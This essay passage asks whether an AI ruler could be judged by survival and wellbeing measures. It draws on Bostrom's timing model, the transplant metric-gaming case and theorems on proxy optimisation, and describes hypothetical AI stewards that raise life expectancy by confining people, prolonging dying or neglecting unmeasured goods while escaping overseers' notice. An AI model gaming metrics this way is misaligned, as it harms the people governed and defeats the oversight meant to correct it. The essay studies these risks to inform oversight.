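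The last row allows for caution. Few people would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so Bostrom assumes that the value of a life grows more slowly than its QALYs, in proportion to QALYs raised to the power 0.74. This figure comes from studies of how people value length of life. Even then, the best time to launch in the model is after 8.4 years, with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

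Caution of this kind doesn't solve the problem of the 0.03 life. It makes people less willing to gamble, but if more QALYs are always better, a certain 42 still beats a certain 40. Discounting at 3% does rule out the 0.03 life, because 33 × 0.03 is about 1, far less than 18, but only because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At 1.5%, 1,400 years at a weight of 0.4 ranks above 40 years in full health. It is strange for a discount rate to determine how much worse a life people should accept in exchange for more of it.

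### Objections and replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them. He also complains that it counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses that the average person would reject a 1,000-year life if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030. He cites no survey, but it seems unlikely that many people would accept a risk close to 97%.

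Häggström's objection about consent matters most for judging a ruler. He argues that nobody should take such a step unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and he faults Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent. In Bostrom's analysis, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. An average hides that conflict, and without a vote or something like it, whoever calculates the average decides whose interests prevail.

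When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that people want things QALYs don't count, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He had left the desire for humanity to continue for later work. He also said he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, only working out what follows from it, since it might be one part of a more complicated ethics.

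Another commenter started from one of the paper's footnotes, according to which the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. At 97%, the model then treats two cases as equal. In one, there is a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years and a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97% of people are certain to die so that the remaining 3% can live 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, as does the case in which everyone lives 1,400 years at a quality of 0.03. Most people would see great moral differences between these three cases.

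Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing part of the population by lottery may be different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Both replies are fair. Bostrom also says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, though he closes by advising people to move quickly toward the technology and be ready to slow down just before deploying it. Häggström calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause" and dreads policymakers getting hold of the paper. On LessWrong, a commenter expected people to quote it loosely as support for speeding up AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. If a launch can be unacceptable even though it raises life expectancy, then so can a ruler who has actually lengthened people's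 lives.

### Can enough years make up for a poor life?

The case of the 0.03 life resembles an older puzzle. In his 1997 guide to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul waiting to be born that can choose between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was cheerful, successful and honoured, and died at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure, like that of someone drunk in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes. If the value of a life is its pleasure multiplied by its length, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's, but most people would still choose Haydn's.

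In his 1986 essay "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life", Derek Parfit compared a "Century of Ecstasy", 100 years of extremely high quality, with a "Drab Eternity", an endless life that is always barely worth living and whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought the century would be the better life, even though every day of the eternity would be worth having. In his view, some of the best things in life are so valuable that no quantity of minor pleasures can replace them.

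Preferring Haydn's life to a vastly longer one of very low quality is natural but hard to do consistently. Most people would choose 154 years at a quality of 0.9 over Haydn's 77 years at a quality of 1. The same reasoning applies each time the length doubles and the quality falls by another tenth. After 33 such steps, the quality is about 0.03 and the life lasts more than 600 billion years. Anyone who still prefers Haydn's life must either reject some step, and say that a slight loss of quality outweighs any amount of extra time, or deny that a chain of improvements always ends in an improvement. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have used similar chains to argue for the second option. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted in the 1920s that a long enough oyster-like life would be better than the finest human one, and held that our distaste for this result is no argument against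 it. Nobody can imagine 600 billion years, so our intuitions about them may be unreliable.

Overseers need to watch for the chain, even if they don't solve the puzzle. Suppose that in each generation a steward offers a change that makes lives 20% longer and 10% less good. Each change raises QALYs by 8%. After ten changes, an 80-year life at a quality of 1 becomes a 495-year life at 0.35, and the total rises from 80 QALYs to about 173. People might approve every change and still be horrified by the combined result, and those born late in the sequence would never have known the earlier life. Comparing each generation only with the one before would miss this, so overseers should also compare people's lives with those at the beginning of the steward's rule.

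Even sick old people usually value their remaining time highly, so a steward that lengthens lives is giving people something they want. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to have excellent health. The people deciding on their behalf expected them to give up more. He uses the study to argue against what he calls the "full cup" view, that living much beyond 70 adds little. He also argues that old age looks unappealing mainly because it now brings illness, pain and loneliness.

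### Countries where long lives and good lives come apart

Surveys can show whether people who live long also think their lives are good. In 2025 Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues published the first results of the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 203,000 people in 22 countries and territories. Respondents answered twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two on each of six subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. Health therefore makes up a sixth of the score.

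Japan had the lowest average, below 6, although its life expectancy, about 85, is among the highest in the world. Indonesia had the highest average, above 8, with a life expectancy of about 71. Nigeria also scored higher than Japan, though the UN projects that its life expectancy in 2026 will be the lowest in the world. If we multiply the scores by life expectancy, as a QALY calculation would, Japan gets at most 85 × 6 = 510 points and Indonesia at least 71 × 8 = 568, so by this measure Japan's 14 extra years don't make up for its lower score.

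Part of the difference may come from how people answer surveys. Japanese respondents tend to avoid the top of a scale, and words like "purpose" don't translate exactly. Interview methods also varied between countries, and people often give rosier answers to an interviewer than to a website. Differences in how people answer could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The study is therefore weak evidence that Indonesians live better than the Japanese, but better evidence that long life doesn't guarantee that people rate their lives highly.

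Such habits matter less when researchers compare a country with itself over time, and the study is meant to question the same people every year. If life expectancy rose under a steward while these people reported less meaning and fewer close relationships, overseers would see a problem that health measures could not detect. They would need to adjust for age, because in the first results, averaged across the countries, flourishing was roughly flat between ages 18 and 49 and higher among older people. An ageing population could therefore raise the average without anyone's life getting better.

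### Life satisfaction multiplied by years

Some economists would replace the QALY with the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Someone who lives 80 years at an average of 7 has 560 WELLBYs. The British Treasury accepted the measure for assessing public projects in 2021 and valued one WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices.

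The WELLBY covers anything that affects how satisfied people are with their lives. A steward could raise the total by reducing loneliness, unemployment or noise, or lower it by making people miserable, even if nobody's health changed. Policy-makers don't have to decide in advance how much friendship matters compared with money, because people's ratings of their own lives already reflect it.

But someone still has to decide which score is as bad as being dead. Suppose life expectancy rises from 80 to 100 under a steward while average satisfaction falls from 7 to 6. If a score of 0 is as bad as death, the lifetime total rises from 560 to 600 points. If death is equivalent to a 2, only the points above 2 count, and the total stays at 400. If death is equivalent to a 3, the total falls from 320 to 300. The survey question doesn't settle which is right. The Treasury's guidance compared WELLBYs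 with QALYs by assuming that a score of 1 is about as bad as death.

The WELLBY also multiplies a score by years lived, so Crisp's oyster objection applies to it too. A life of 1,400 years at a score of 0.3 has 420 points, more than 40 years at a perfect 10. People who have lowered their expectations can also give high scores, as the widows in Sen's example did when rating their health. And the measure gives no weight to a freedom that people have stopped missing. If most citizens found politics tiresome, a steward could gradually end elections and WELLBYs might go up.

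### Years that pass a minimum

Years of Good Life, a measure that Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues proposed in 2021, counts a year in full if the person is out of poverty, has no serious physical or cognitive limitations, and is reasonably satisfied with life. Otherwise the year counts as zero. The researchers combine the share of people who meet all these conditions at each age with a life table, the same method Sullivan used to subtract years of disability.

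Countries differ much more in good years than in life expectancy. A 20-year-old woman could expect 58 more good years in Sweden but only 10 in Yemen. Women live longer than men almost everywhere, yet in most developing countries they had fewer good years. Sen inferred unequal treatment from the death rates of girls and boys, and counting good years can reveal it among women who survive.

The minimum stops tiny benefits from adding up. If the 0.03 life falls below it, 1,400 years of that life count as zero, and so would a million years. This fits Parfit's judgment that some lives can't be improved enough by making them longer. The drawback is that a small improvement at the threshold takes a life's years from counting as zero to counting in full. A steward that wanted a higher total would help people just below the minimum and neglect those far below it, and it would gain nothing by improving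 a life that already met the minimum.

Disabled people have more reason to object to this measure than to the DALY, because it counts none of the years a person lives with a serious physical limitation, even if she has enough money and loves her life. The DALY deducts only part of each such year. The measure also leaves out political freedom. A well-fed, fit and contented population would score the same whether or not it had any say in its government.

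### Measures of what people are able to do

Capability measures come closest to assessing freedom directly. In 2012, Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published the ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults that covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each question has four possible answers about what people can do or have. The answers on autonomy, for example, range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be at all independent. Researchers used a survey of the British public to convert the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

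Economists can multiply this score by years, as they do with quality weights, to get years of full capability. Some prefer to count years of sufficient capability, giving no extra credit above a level judged to be enough. A health service using the second measure would concentrate on people who lack the basics, as Nussbaum's idea of a minimum recommends.

The ICECAP-A would catch some harms that a perfect health measure would miss. If a steward chose everybody's job and spouse, people might notice that they could no longer be independent, and their scores would fall even if their health was excellent and they liked what they got. A life satisfaction question would detect the loss only if it made them less satisfied. Adding up the five ICECAP-A answers still lets a gain in enjoyment make up for a loss of autonomy, which Nussbaum's approach forbids, so overseers should look at each answer before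 the total.

People also have to recognise a lost option to report it. Someone who has never been allowed to choose a career may sincerely say that they are able to be completely independent, because they are thinking of cooking, dressing and paying bills. Ratti and Graves point out that technology can change people's idea of what a capability is, as social media has done with personal relationships. If citizens came to think of friendship as daily conversation with the steward, they could give the highest answer on attachment without knowing anyone well.

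The questionnaire has no questions about voting, protest or the removal of a ruler. Its designers wanted to compare health and social care, and treatments such as hip replacements don't affect the right to vote. A person could therefore get full marks on all five subjects in a country where nobody could dismiss the steward. Overseers would have to check separately whether people could dismiss it, for example by finding out whether courts have ever ruled against the steward and whether it complied, and whether citizens who campaigned to end its rule kept their jobs, homes and medical care.

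## How survival figures can rise while lives get worse

People can live long without living well even when no one intends it, as the Japanese survey scores suggest. The gap can also widen because someone has a reason to raise the survival figures. Hospitals have raised theirs by drawing out deaths and turning patients away. Prisons and zoos sometimes have low death rates because they confine those in their care, and health services can improve measured outcomes by neglecting unmeasured ones. An AI steward could do all of this across a whole country, with better medicine.

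### Prolonging dying

In September 2018, surgeons at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey gave Darryl Young a new heart. He suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. In recordings of the transplant team's meetings obtained by ProPublica, Mark Zucker, who directed the heart and lung transplant programmes, told his staff in April 2019 that they had to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next official report on survival rates. He also warned them not to offer the family palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than prolonging life, until September, a year after the operation, though he called this "very unethical".

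Zucker was worried about the one-year survival rate for transplant patients. Of the 38 people who received hearts at Newark in 2018, six had already died, leaving a survival rate of 84.2%. The national rate was 91.5% for transplants between January 2016 and June 2018. A seventh death would have lowered Newark's rate to 81.6%. If a hospital's rate fell too far below the one predicted by a federal formula, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, could audit the hospital and stop paying for its transplants. More than 20 programmes had lost Medicare funding in the previous decade, and most had closed.

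At a meeting in May, Zucker argued that a programme that shuts down saves nobody. The argument has some merit, since the hospital performed dozens of heart transplants a year. But it assumes that Newark's programme was good enough to be worth saving, which is what the survival rate was meant to test.

Young had chosen his sister Andrea to make medical decisions for him if he couldn't. She borrowed neurology textbooks from a library to prepare questions for his doctors. No doctor asked her what treatment she wanted for him until late July, ten months after the operation. In September he reached the first anniversary of the operation, still in a vegetative state, and was counted as a survivor. He died on 12 September 2022, according to ProPublica. On the recordings, a surgeon also recalled a lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died the same day.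 According to another patient's medical record, he would remain in hospital through 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary".

Federal inspectors investigated after the story appeared, and in December 2019 they found that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious level of violation, ProPublica reported. The finding was based on mistakes that the hospital had left uncorrected, not on the decision to keep Young alive. After a heart patient suffered brain damage in March 2018, the hospital's own report recommended a review of its blood pressure monitoring equipment, but the inspectors found no evidence that anyone carried it out. Another patient suffered brain damage less than a month after the first, and Young did in September. Doctors had written in Young's file that his overall prognosis was poor, but the inspectors found no evidence that the doctors had told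 his next of kin.

The hospital disputed some of the findings. According to ProPublica (2020), it announced Zucker's departure in 2020. The hospital also said that its outside lawyers, helped by transplant experts, had concluded that worries about survival rates had not affected Young's care. The recordings make this hard to accept, at least for what the team chose not to tell the family. Young's sister sued the hospital in 2024.

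The survival rate had worked well as an indicator, falling in a year when the programme was repeating its mistakes. But it was also a target, which gave the team a reason to influence when a patient died, and this was easier than improving the surgery. Among 38 patients, one death changed the rate by 2.6 percentage points.

### What became of the one-year rule

CMS's *Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction* (2019) removed the test as a condition for renewing a programme's Medicare approval from 29 November 2019, though new programmes still had to pass it. Young's case can't have prompted the change, because CMS had published the proposal on 20 September 2018, the day before his operation. According to Relias Media's *CMS Publishes Final Rules to Reduce Regulatory Paperwork Burdens*, CMS was concerned that the test had led programmes to avoid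 transplants for certain patients and let usable organs go to waste. Some people who commented on the proposal feared that bad programmes would escape notice. Others wanted better measures, such as long-term survival and deaths on the waiting list. CMS decided to rely on inspections, complaints and the survival rates that a national registry would go on publishing.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, also reviewed programmes by one-year survival. OPTN (2021) proposed measures that would cover more phases of care. OPTN (2025) lists the four measures that replaced the previous two: deaths before transplant, the share of offered organs that a programme accepts, survival of the transplanted organ to 90 days, and its survival to one year among patients who get past day 90.

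None of these would have exposed what happened to Young. His new heart was beating on day 90 and on day 365, so he would have counted as a success on both survival measures. Overseers could look for an unusual number of deaths just after those days, but national life expectancy has no such cutoff. If an AI steward kept half of all dying people in intensive care for an extra six months, life expectancy would rise by three months, about as much as Brazil gained in all of 2025. HALE would also rise slightly, and QALYs would fall only if the public judged such a state worse than death.

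Better evidence would come from asking families, soon after a death, whether doctors explained the alternatives and followed the patient's wishes. Someone outside the hospital would have to ask. Newark's internal complaints line and ethics team had received no complaints about transplant patients. The story came out because staff gave a journalist recordings, and the inspectors faulted them for sharing patient information. An AI that ran a country's hospitals might control both the complaints line and the recordings. Researchers have already trained a program for treating sepsis on whether patients survived for 90 days, which is the same kind of target.

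### Refusing patients who might die

A survival rate after surgery leaves out everyone the surgeons refuse. Suppose 100 people need a transplant, and 80 of them would have a 95% chance of living another year with one, while the other 20 would have a 70% chance. If the hospital treats everyone, 76 + 14 = 90 are alive after a year and its survival rate is 90%. If it refuses the 20 sickest, its rate rises to 95%. But if only 40% of the sickest survive the year without a transplant, 76 + 8 = 84 people are alive, six fewer than if the hospital had treated everyone. The loss is smaller if the organs go to other patients instead of being wasted.

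Heart surgeons faced a similar incentive around 1990, when New York, soon followed by Pennsylvania, began to publish death rates after bypass operations. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published a survey of Pennsylvania doctors in 1996. In it, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for them. David Dranove and three colleagues (2003) examined Medicare records of elderly heart patients in the two states and elsewhere, and found that after publication began, bypass operations went to healthier patients than before and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

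Other research was more favourable. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that the death rate among elderly New Yorkers in the 30 days after a bypass fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Some surgeons probably did improve, but Peterson's death rates cover only people who had the operation, so a healthier mix of patients could lower them. Dranove and his colleagues also followed heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, which makes their study better evidence about whether patients as a whole gained.

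Publishers of surgeons' survival figures adjust them for how ill the patients were. Surgeons then have no reason to refuse patients to protect their figures if the formula captures those patients' risk, but they still have a reason to refuse patients who look frailer in person than on paper.

The remedy is to count everyone who needs the treatment, and OPTN's new measures move in that direction. Since summer 2024 its committee has reviewed programmes whose ratio for deaths on the waiting list is above 1.75, according to *For Transplant Center Professionals*, a page from SRTR, the registry that publishes the programmes' results. A programme that refuses weak organs or leaves sick patients waiting should now score worse on at least one measure.

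### Changing who is born or admitted

A national life table covers everyone who lives in the country, so a steward cannot improve it by refusing to treat people. The steward could still influence who lives there. Australia and Canada can refuse visas to some applicants because their medical care would cost too much. They do this to protect their budgets, but it also keeps some sick people out of their health statistics.

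Life expectancy can rise because fewer babies with life-shortening conditions are born. Suppose 99 of 100 babies would live to 80 and one has a condition that would end her life at 20. Life expectancy at birth is 79.4 years. If the baby with the condition is never born, life expectancy rises to 80, though nobody lives longer.

Such effects show up in figures from Denmark and Texas. Denmark began to offer prenatal screening for Down's syndrome to all pregnant women in 2004. The number of babies born there with the condition fell from between 55 and 65 a year to just over 30 a year in 2005 and 2006, according to Charlotte Ekelund and colleagues (2008). In Texas, infant deaths rose by 12.9% between 2021 and 2022, after the state banned most abortions, compared with 1.8% in the rest of the country. Alison Gemmill and colleagues (2024) found that deaths from congenital conditions rose by 22.9%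 in Texas and fell slightly elsewhere. At least part of the change in Texas probably came from which pregnancies continued, so the whole of it should not be read as worse care for newborns.

A government with a survival target has a motive to influence a woman's decision about her own pregnancy, and critics accuse Cuba's health service of pressing women with risky pregnancies to end them. Disability advocates object to screening even without such pressure. They argue that a state shows which choice it prefers when it pays for a test but gives little help to families who continue the pregnancy.

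DALYs make the problem worse. Every death adds to the total, so it would reach zero only in a world with no people. Dividing by population fixes this, but a steward could still lower the average by preventing the births of people likely to be ill. By contrast, each additional life worth more than zero raises total QALYs, so a steward trying to maximize them would have a reason to press women to have children they didn't want.

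No health measure can therefore reliably detect this kind of selection. Overseers would need to count births and terminations by condition, and ask women whether anyone had pressured them to terminate. They could also check whether families with disabled children get the help the law promises.

### Safety through confinement

Many deaths come from things people choose to do. A governing AI could prevent some of them by banning motorcycles, alcohol and mountaineering, and more by keeping people at home under medical supervision. Prisons are an extreme case of this kind of control, and some prisoners die at lower rates than comparable people outside.

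In a 2007 report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Christopher Mumola found that the death rate in state prisons from 2001 to 2004 was 19% lower than in the general population. Among Black prisoners it was 57% lower than among Black residents, while white and Hispanic prisoners died at slightly higher rates than their counterparts outside. Confinement was therefore associated with fewer deaths only in the group that faced the most danger outside, including murder, and often had the least access to doctors. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that prisons may not ignore inmates' serious medical needs, a guarantee that free Americans do not have.

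Several things distort the comparison. Prisons release some dying inmates early, so those deaths count outside, and people too ill to commit a crime are more common in the general population than in prison. Some harm also appears only after release. Ingrid Binswanger and colleagues (2007) found that people released from prisons in Washington State were 12.7 times as likely to die in their first two weeks out as other residents, mostly because of drug overdoses. Evelyn Patterson (2013) studied New York parolees and estimated that each additional year in prison raised their odds of dying after release by about 16%. Former prisoners differ from other people in many other ways, so these studies can't attribute all the deaths to prison. They do show that a death rate measured inside prisons can miss much of what happens to prisoners.

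Morgane Tidière and colleagues (2016) compared more than 50 mammal species and found that 84% generally lived longer in zoos than in the wild. The benefit was greatest for short-lived species that lose many animals to predators and disease in the wild. It was smaller for long-lived species, some of which did worse in captivity. Ros Clubb and colleagues (2008) found that female African elephants born in zoos lived a median of 16.9 years, compared with 56.0 in Kenya's Amboseli National Park.

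The comparison depends heavily on which wild population is used. The Amboseli figure leaves out elephants killed by people, and including them lowers it to 35.9 years. Zoos also have nearly complete records for each animal, while field workers must often infer a death from a disappearance. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain for many species, though prey animals such as gazelles can be expected to live longer without predators.

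Living longer in captivity doesn't show that an animal is better off. Clubb and Mason (2003) found that carnivores that roam widely in the wild, such as polar bears, pace more in captivity than carnivores that roam less. Hardly anyone would choose prison in order to live longer, though most people accept smaller losses of liberty for safety, such as seat-belt laws. In 2020 many governments barred visitors from nursing homes to keep COVID-19 out, which probably saved lives but left residents without their families for months. Whether a restriction like that is worthwhile depends partly on whether the people under it agreed to it and can end it.

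Life expectancy, HALE and DALYs would all improve under a steward that confined people safely. The ICECAP-A's question about independence would be more likely to reveal the loss of freedom, as would a life satisfaction survey if people still minded. Overseers should also check whether people may leave and how many try. Comparing how long leavers and stayers live could mislead them, because people who had depended on the steward for food, medicine and protection might die sooner after leaving, as released prisoners do, making the steward look better than it was.

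### Neglecting what nobody measures

In 2004 the British government began paying family doctors for meeting targets, such as controlling the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. At 148 English practices, Tim Doran and colleagues (2011) tracked 23 aspects of care that earned payments and 19 that did not. The paid aspects improved, but by 2007 the unpaid ones were slightly worse than expected from earlier trends. The doctors meant no harm, but they had limited time and the payments led them to spend more of it on the targeted care.

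In a simple model, a society divides 10 units of resources between health, h, and another good, f, such as free time with friends. The value of people's lives is √h + √f, so the first units of each good matter most. The survival figures measure only √h.

| Health (h) | Other good (f) | Measured part (√h) | True value (√h + √f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 (+18%) | 4.38 (−2%) |
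| 9 | 1 | 3.00 (+34%) | 4.00 (−11%) |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 (+41%) | 3.16 (−29%) |

Moving the first two units, from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3, raises measured health by 18% and lowers true value by only 2%, which people might not notice. Moving the last unit does the most damage, cutting true value by about a fifth for a 5% gain in measured health.

If the steward takes over a country that has neglected health, with 1 unit for health and 9 for the other good, moving to 5 and 5 more than doubles the measured part and raises true value by 12%. This early success would give people good reason to trust the steward. But if it kept shifting units to health, true value would eventually fall below where it started.

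Economic growth doesn't necessarily make people better off. Suppose the steward doubles the society's resources to 20 units and spends everything on health. The measured part doubles, but true value is √20 = 4.47, the same as with 10 units divided equally.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources limit how much there can be of all of them together. The robot raises its score on that goal until it cannot raise it any more.

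The first result is that if the robot's changes settle at some final state, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by lowering one of these features a little more and using the freed resources for a feature that is scored.

That final state need not be terrible, but the paper's main theorem gives conditions under which it is. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature the goal leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, people end up below any given level of well-being, whichever features the goal mentions.

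The example with 10 units doesn't meet the second condition, because f can't fall below 0, so the loss stops at 29%. Some goods can fall below zero, as when people lose all political freedom and are then persecuted. Suppose f may be negative, h + f is still 10, and true value is −e⁻ʰ − e⁻ᶠ, which also rises with both goods. True value is about −0.01 at 5 and 5, about −1 at 10 and 0, and about −148 with 15 units of health and −5 of freedom. As more units move from freedom to health, the health figures keep improving while true value falls without limit.

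The argument depends largely on the assumptions that the robot pursues its score as far as possible, that nobody ever changes the goal, and that the measured and unmeasured goods always compete in the end. A real steward might stop well short of the highest possible score. A steward aiming for long lives would also have some reason to protect friendship, because lonely people die sooner, though it would have less reason as medicine improved.

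Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned feature constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, though they grant that this is hard when nobody can list the features. The other is to let people update the goal or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Each new goal should name the features for which an extra unit is worth most. With 1 unit of health and 9 of the other good, an extra unit of health is worth about three times as much as an extra unit of the other good, so people should ask for health. At 5 and 5 the two are worth the same, and people should stop asking for more health.

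This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. If it may destroy something good that nobody mentioned for a tiny gain, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. People must also remain able to change the robot's goal, which for an AI steward means keeping the power to overrule or dismiss it.

### Later results on capable optimisers

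*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens as agents become more capable at pursuing goals that score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Raising life expectancy is one such goal. The paper gives conditions under which almost any fixed goal of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because specifying a safe goal would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, an agent that acts simply or at random is harmless, and limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

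This result weakens the premise that a bad ruler would be unlikely to deliver good health, because here the danger comes from competence. But it is a theorem about an agent that pursues one fixed outcome with full knowledge of its surroundings, and it doesn't show that a real steward would be built that way.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weaker failure, in which optimising a proxy further stops helping, from a stronger one, in which it makes things worse. Which one occurs depends on how often the proxy is extremely wrong. Suppose an AI compares a million policies and picks the one with the highest predicted gain in survival. It will probably pick a good policy if large gains nearly always come from better care, but if a few policies score very highly because they confine people or prolong dying, a search that large is likely to find them.

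*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines goals that slightly reward a means as though it were an end. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching its real goal but can do so only once in 1,000 days, an average of 0.1 points a day. If it also earns one point for each day it keeps something useful for reaching that goal, it will score higher by keeping that thing forever. Survival is partly a means to other things people want, so a governing AI rewarded for each year people stay alive might keep extending lives without ever helping people do what they wanted those years for.

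### Christiano's slow failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how measures could improve across a whole society while lives get worse. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or raising reported life satisfaction, with the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime or helping people live well. Machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep those that raise a score, so it improves our ability to reach the easily measured goals much faster than the harder ones. In his scenario, people notice the gap and correct the scores for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to do so. He thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

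In a comment on his own post, Paul Christiano added that this kind of failure would probably not involve AI systems killing people. He expects developers to prevent that, but thinks people would have to understand facts beyond human comprehension to see the deeper problem. If he is right, we should expect good survival figures while such a failure is under way.

Others doubt that things would go this way. Carl Shulman replied that such halfway states are unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose control almost completely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this part of Christiano's scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim that any of its objections is decisive. Shulman's objection suggests that the period of good figures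 and worsening lives might be short. That is not much comfort to people living under a steward, who would have to notice the problem in that time.

Adding measures helps, but the theorem applies to any goal that leaves something out. Overseers should therefore keep some measures that the steward is never rewarded for, and should check both its results and what it takes resources from. In the example with 10 units, moving from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3 lowers true value by 2%, probably too little for a survey to detect, but cuts the resources for the other good by 40%. Budgets, opening hours and records of how people spend their days could show such a change years before people reported worse lives.

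## What survival figures have shown about human governments

The record of human governments tests the third premise, that a bad ruler would be unlikely to deliver long and healthy lives. Two of the most closely studied cases are the Soviet Union, where death rates revealed trouble that most observers had missed, and Cuba, which for decades reported very few infant deaths while allowing no free elections. In both countries, the government being judged also compiled the statistics.

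### The Soviet Union in the 1970s

In 1976 the French academic Emmanuel Todd published *La Chute finale* (The Final Fall), which predicted that the Soviet Union would dissolve within "ten, twenty or thirty years". It dissolved fifteen years later. While other experts studied Soviet output and military strength, Todd looked at suicide and infant mortality, both of which had risen markedly, according to Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*.

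A lasting rise in infant mortality is rare in peacetime, but the Soviet rate began to rise in 1971 after falling for two decades. Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach documented the rise in a report based on the Soviet government's own publications, and The New York Review of Books brought their report to a wider public in 1981. A reader who wrote to the magazine to dispute its gloomy account still accepted that infant mortality had risen by 36% between 1970–71 and 1975–76.

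Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, said in 1967 that life expectancy was "a kind of summary of all that is being done for man". Once infant mortality rose, his government stopped publishing the rate. The next official figures came out in October 1986, after a gap of 12 years. They gave 24.7 deaths per 1,000 births for 1970, 27.3 for 1980 and 26 for 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). A government whose infant mortality was still falling would have had little reason to stop publishing it, so the gap was itself evidence that the rate was no longer falling.

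It is less certain that more babies were dying. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver argued in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* that the evidence for a real rise after 1971 was weak, because officials may have been registering more of the deaths. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 babies in a region die, and officials record 25 of those deaths. If they later record 35, the reported rate rises by 40% even though the same share of babies died.

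In 1981 Alexander Smirnov of the State Planning Committee admitted to a rise of at least 13% and gave the same explanation, according to *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality* in The Christian Science Monitor. He had an obvious interest in believing it. *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), an article in a Soviet paediatric journal, reported that the rise between 1972 and 1976 was much steeper in the countryside (55.5%) than in the cities (23.6%). Both explanations fit this difference, since rural areas probably had the worst registers as well as the worst clinics.

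The figures for adults are harder to dismiss, because a register that misses newborns in a remote village will seldom miss a middle-aged factory worker. According to the Population Reference Bureau, life expectancy in Russia had caught up with the American figure by the early 1960s, then began to fall while the American one rose. In the 1970s death rates rose among people aged 40 to 59 but not among those aged 5 to 40. *Patterns of Cohort Mortality in the Soviet Population* lists "cohort replacement" as a possible explanation, meaning that less healthy generations were replacing healthier ones at those ages. People who went hungry as children in the 1930s and 1940s could have been dying early in the 1970s because of what happened under Stalin, so the rise may be weaker evidence about Brezhnev's government than it seems.

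Todd was right that the Soviet Union was in serious trouble, though one of his two indicators may have exaggerated it. His method has only one famous success, a prediction that allowed up to thirty years for the collapse. In 1970, the dissident Andrei Amalrik had already predicted a Soviet collapse on largely political grounds.

Russian death rates rose sharply after Communist rule ended. Men's life expectancy fell from 63.9 years in 1990 to 58.9 in 1993, according to The Moscow Times' *Statistics Spell Social Collapse*. Russians had more say in their government in those years than they ever had under the Communist Party, but anyone who judged the two systems by life expectancy alone would have preferred the dictatorship.

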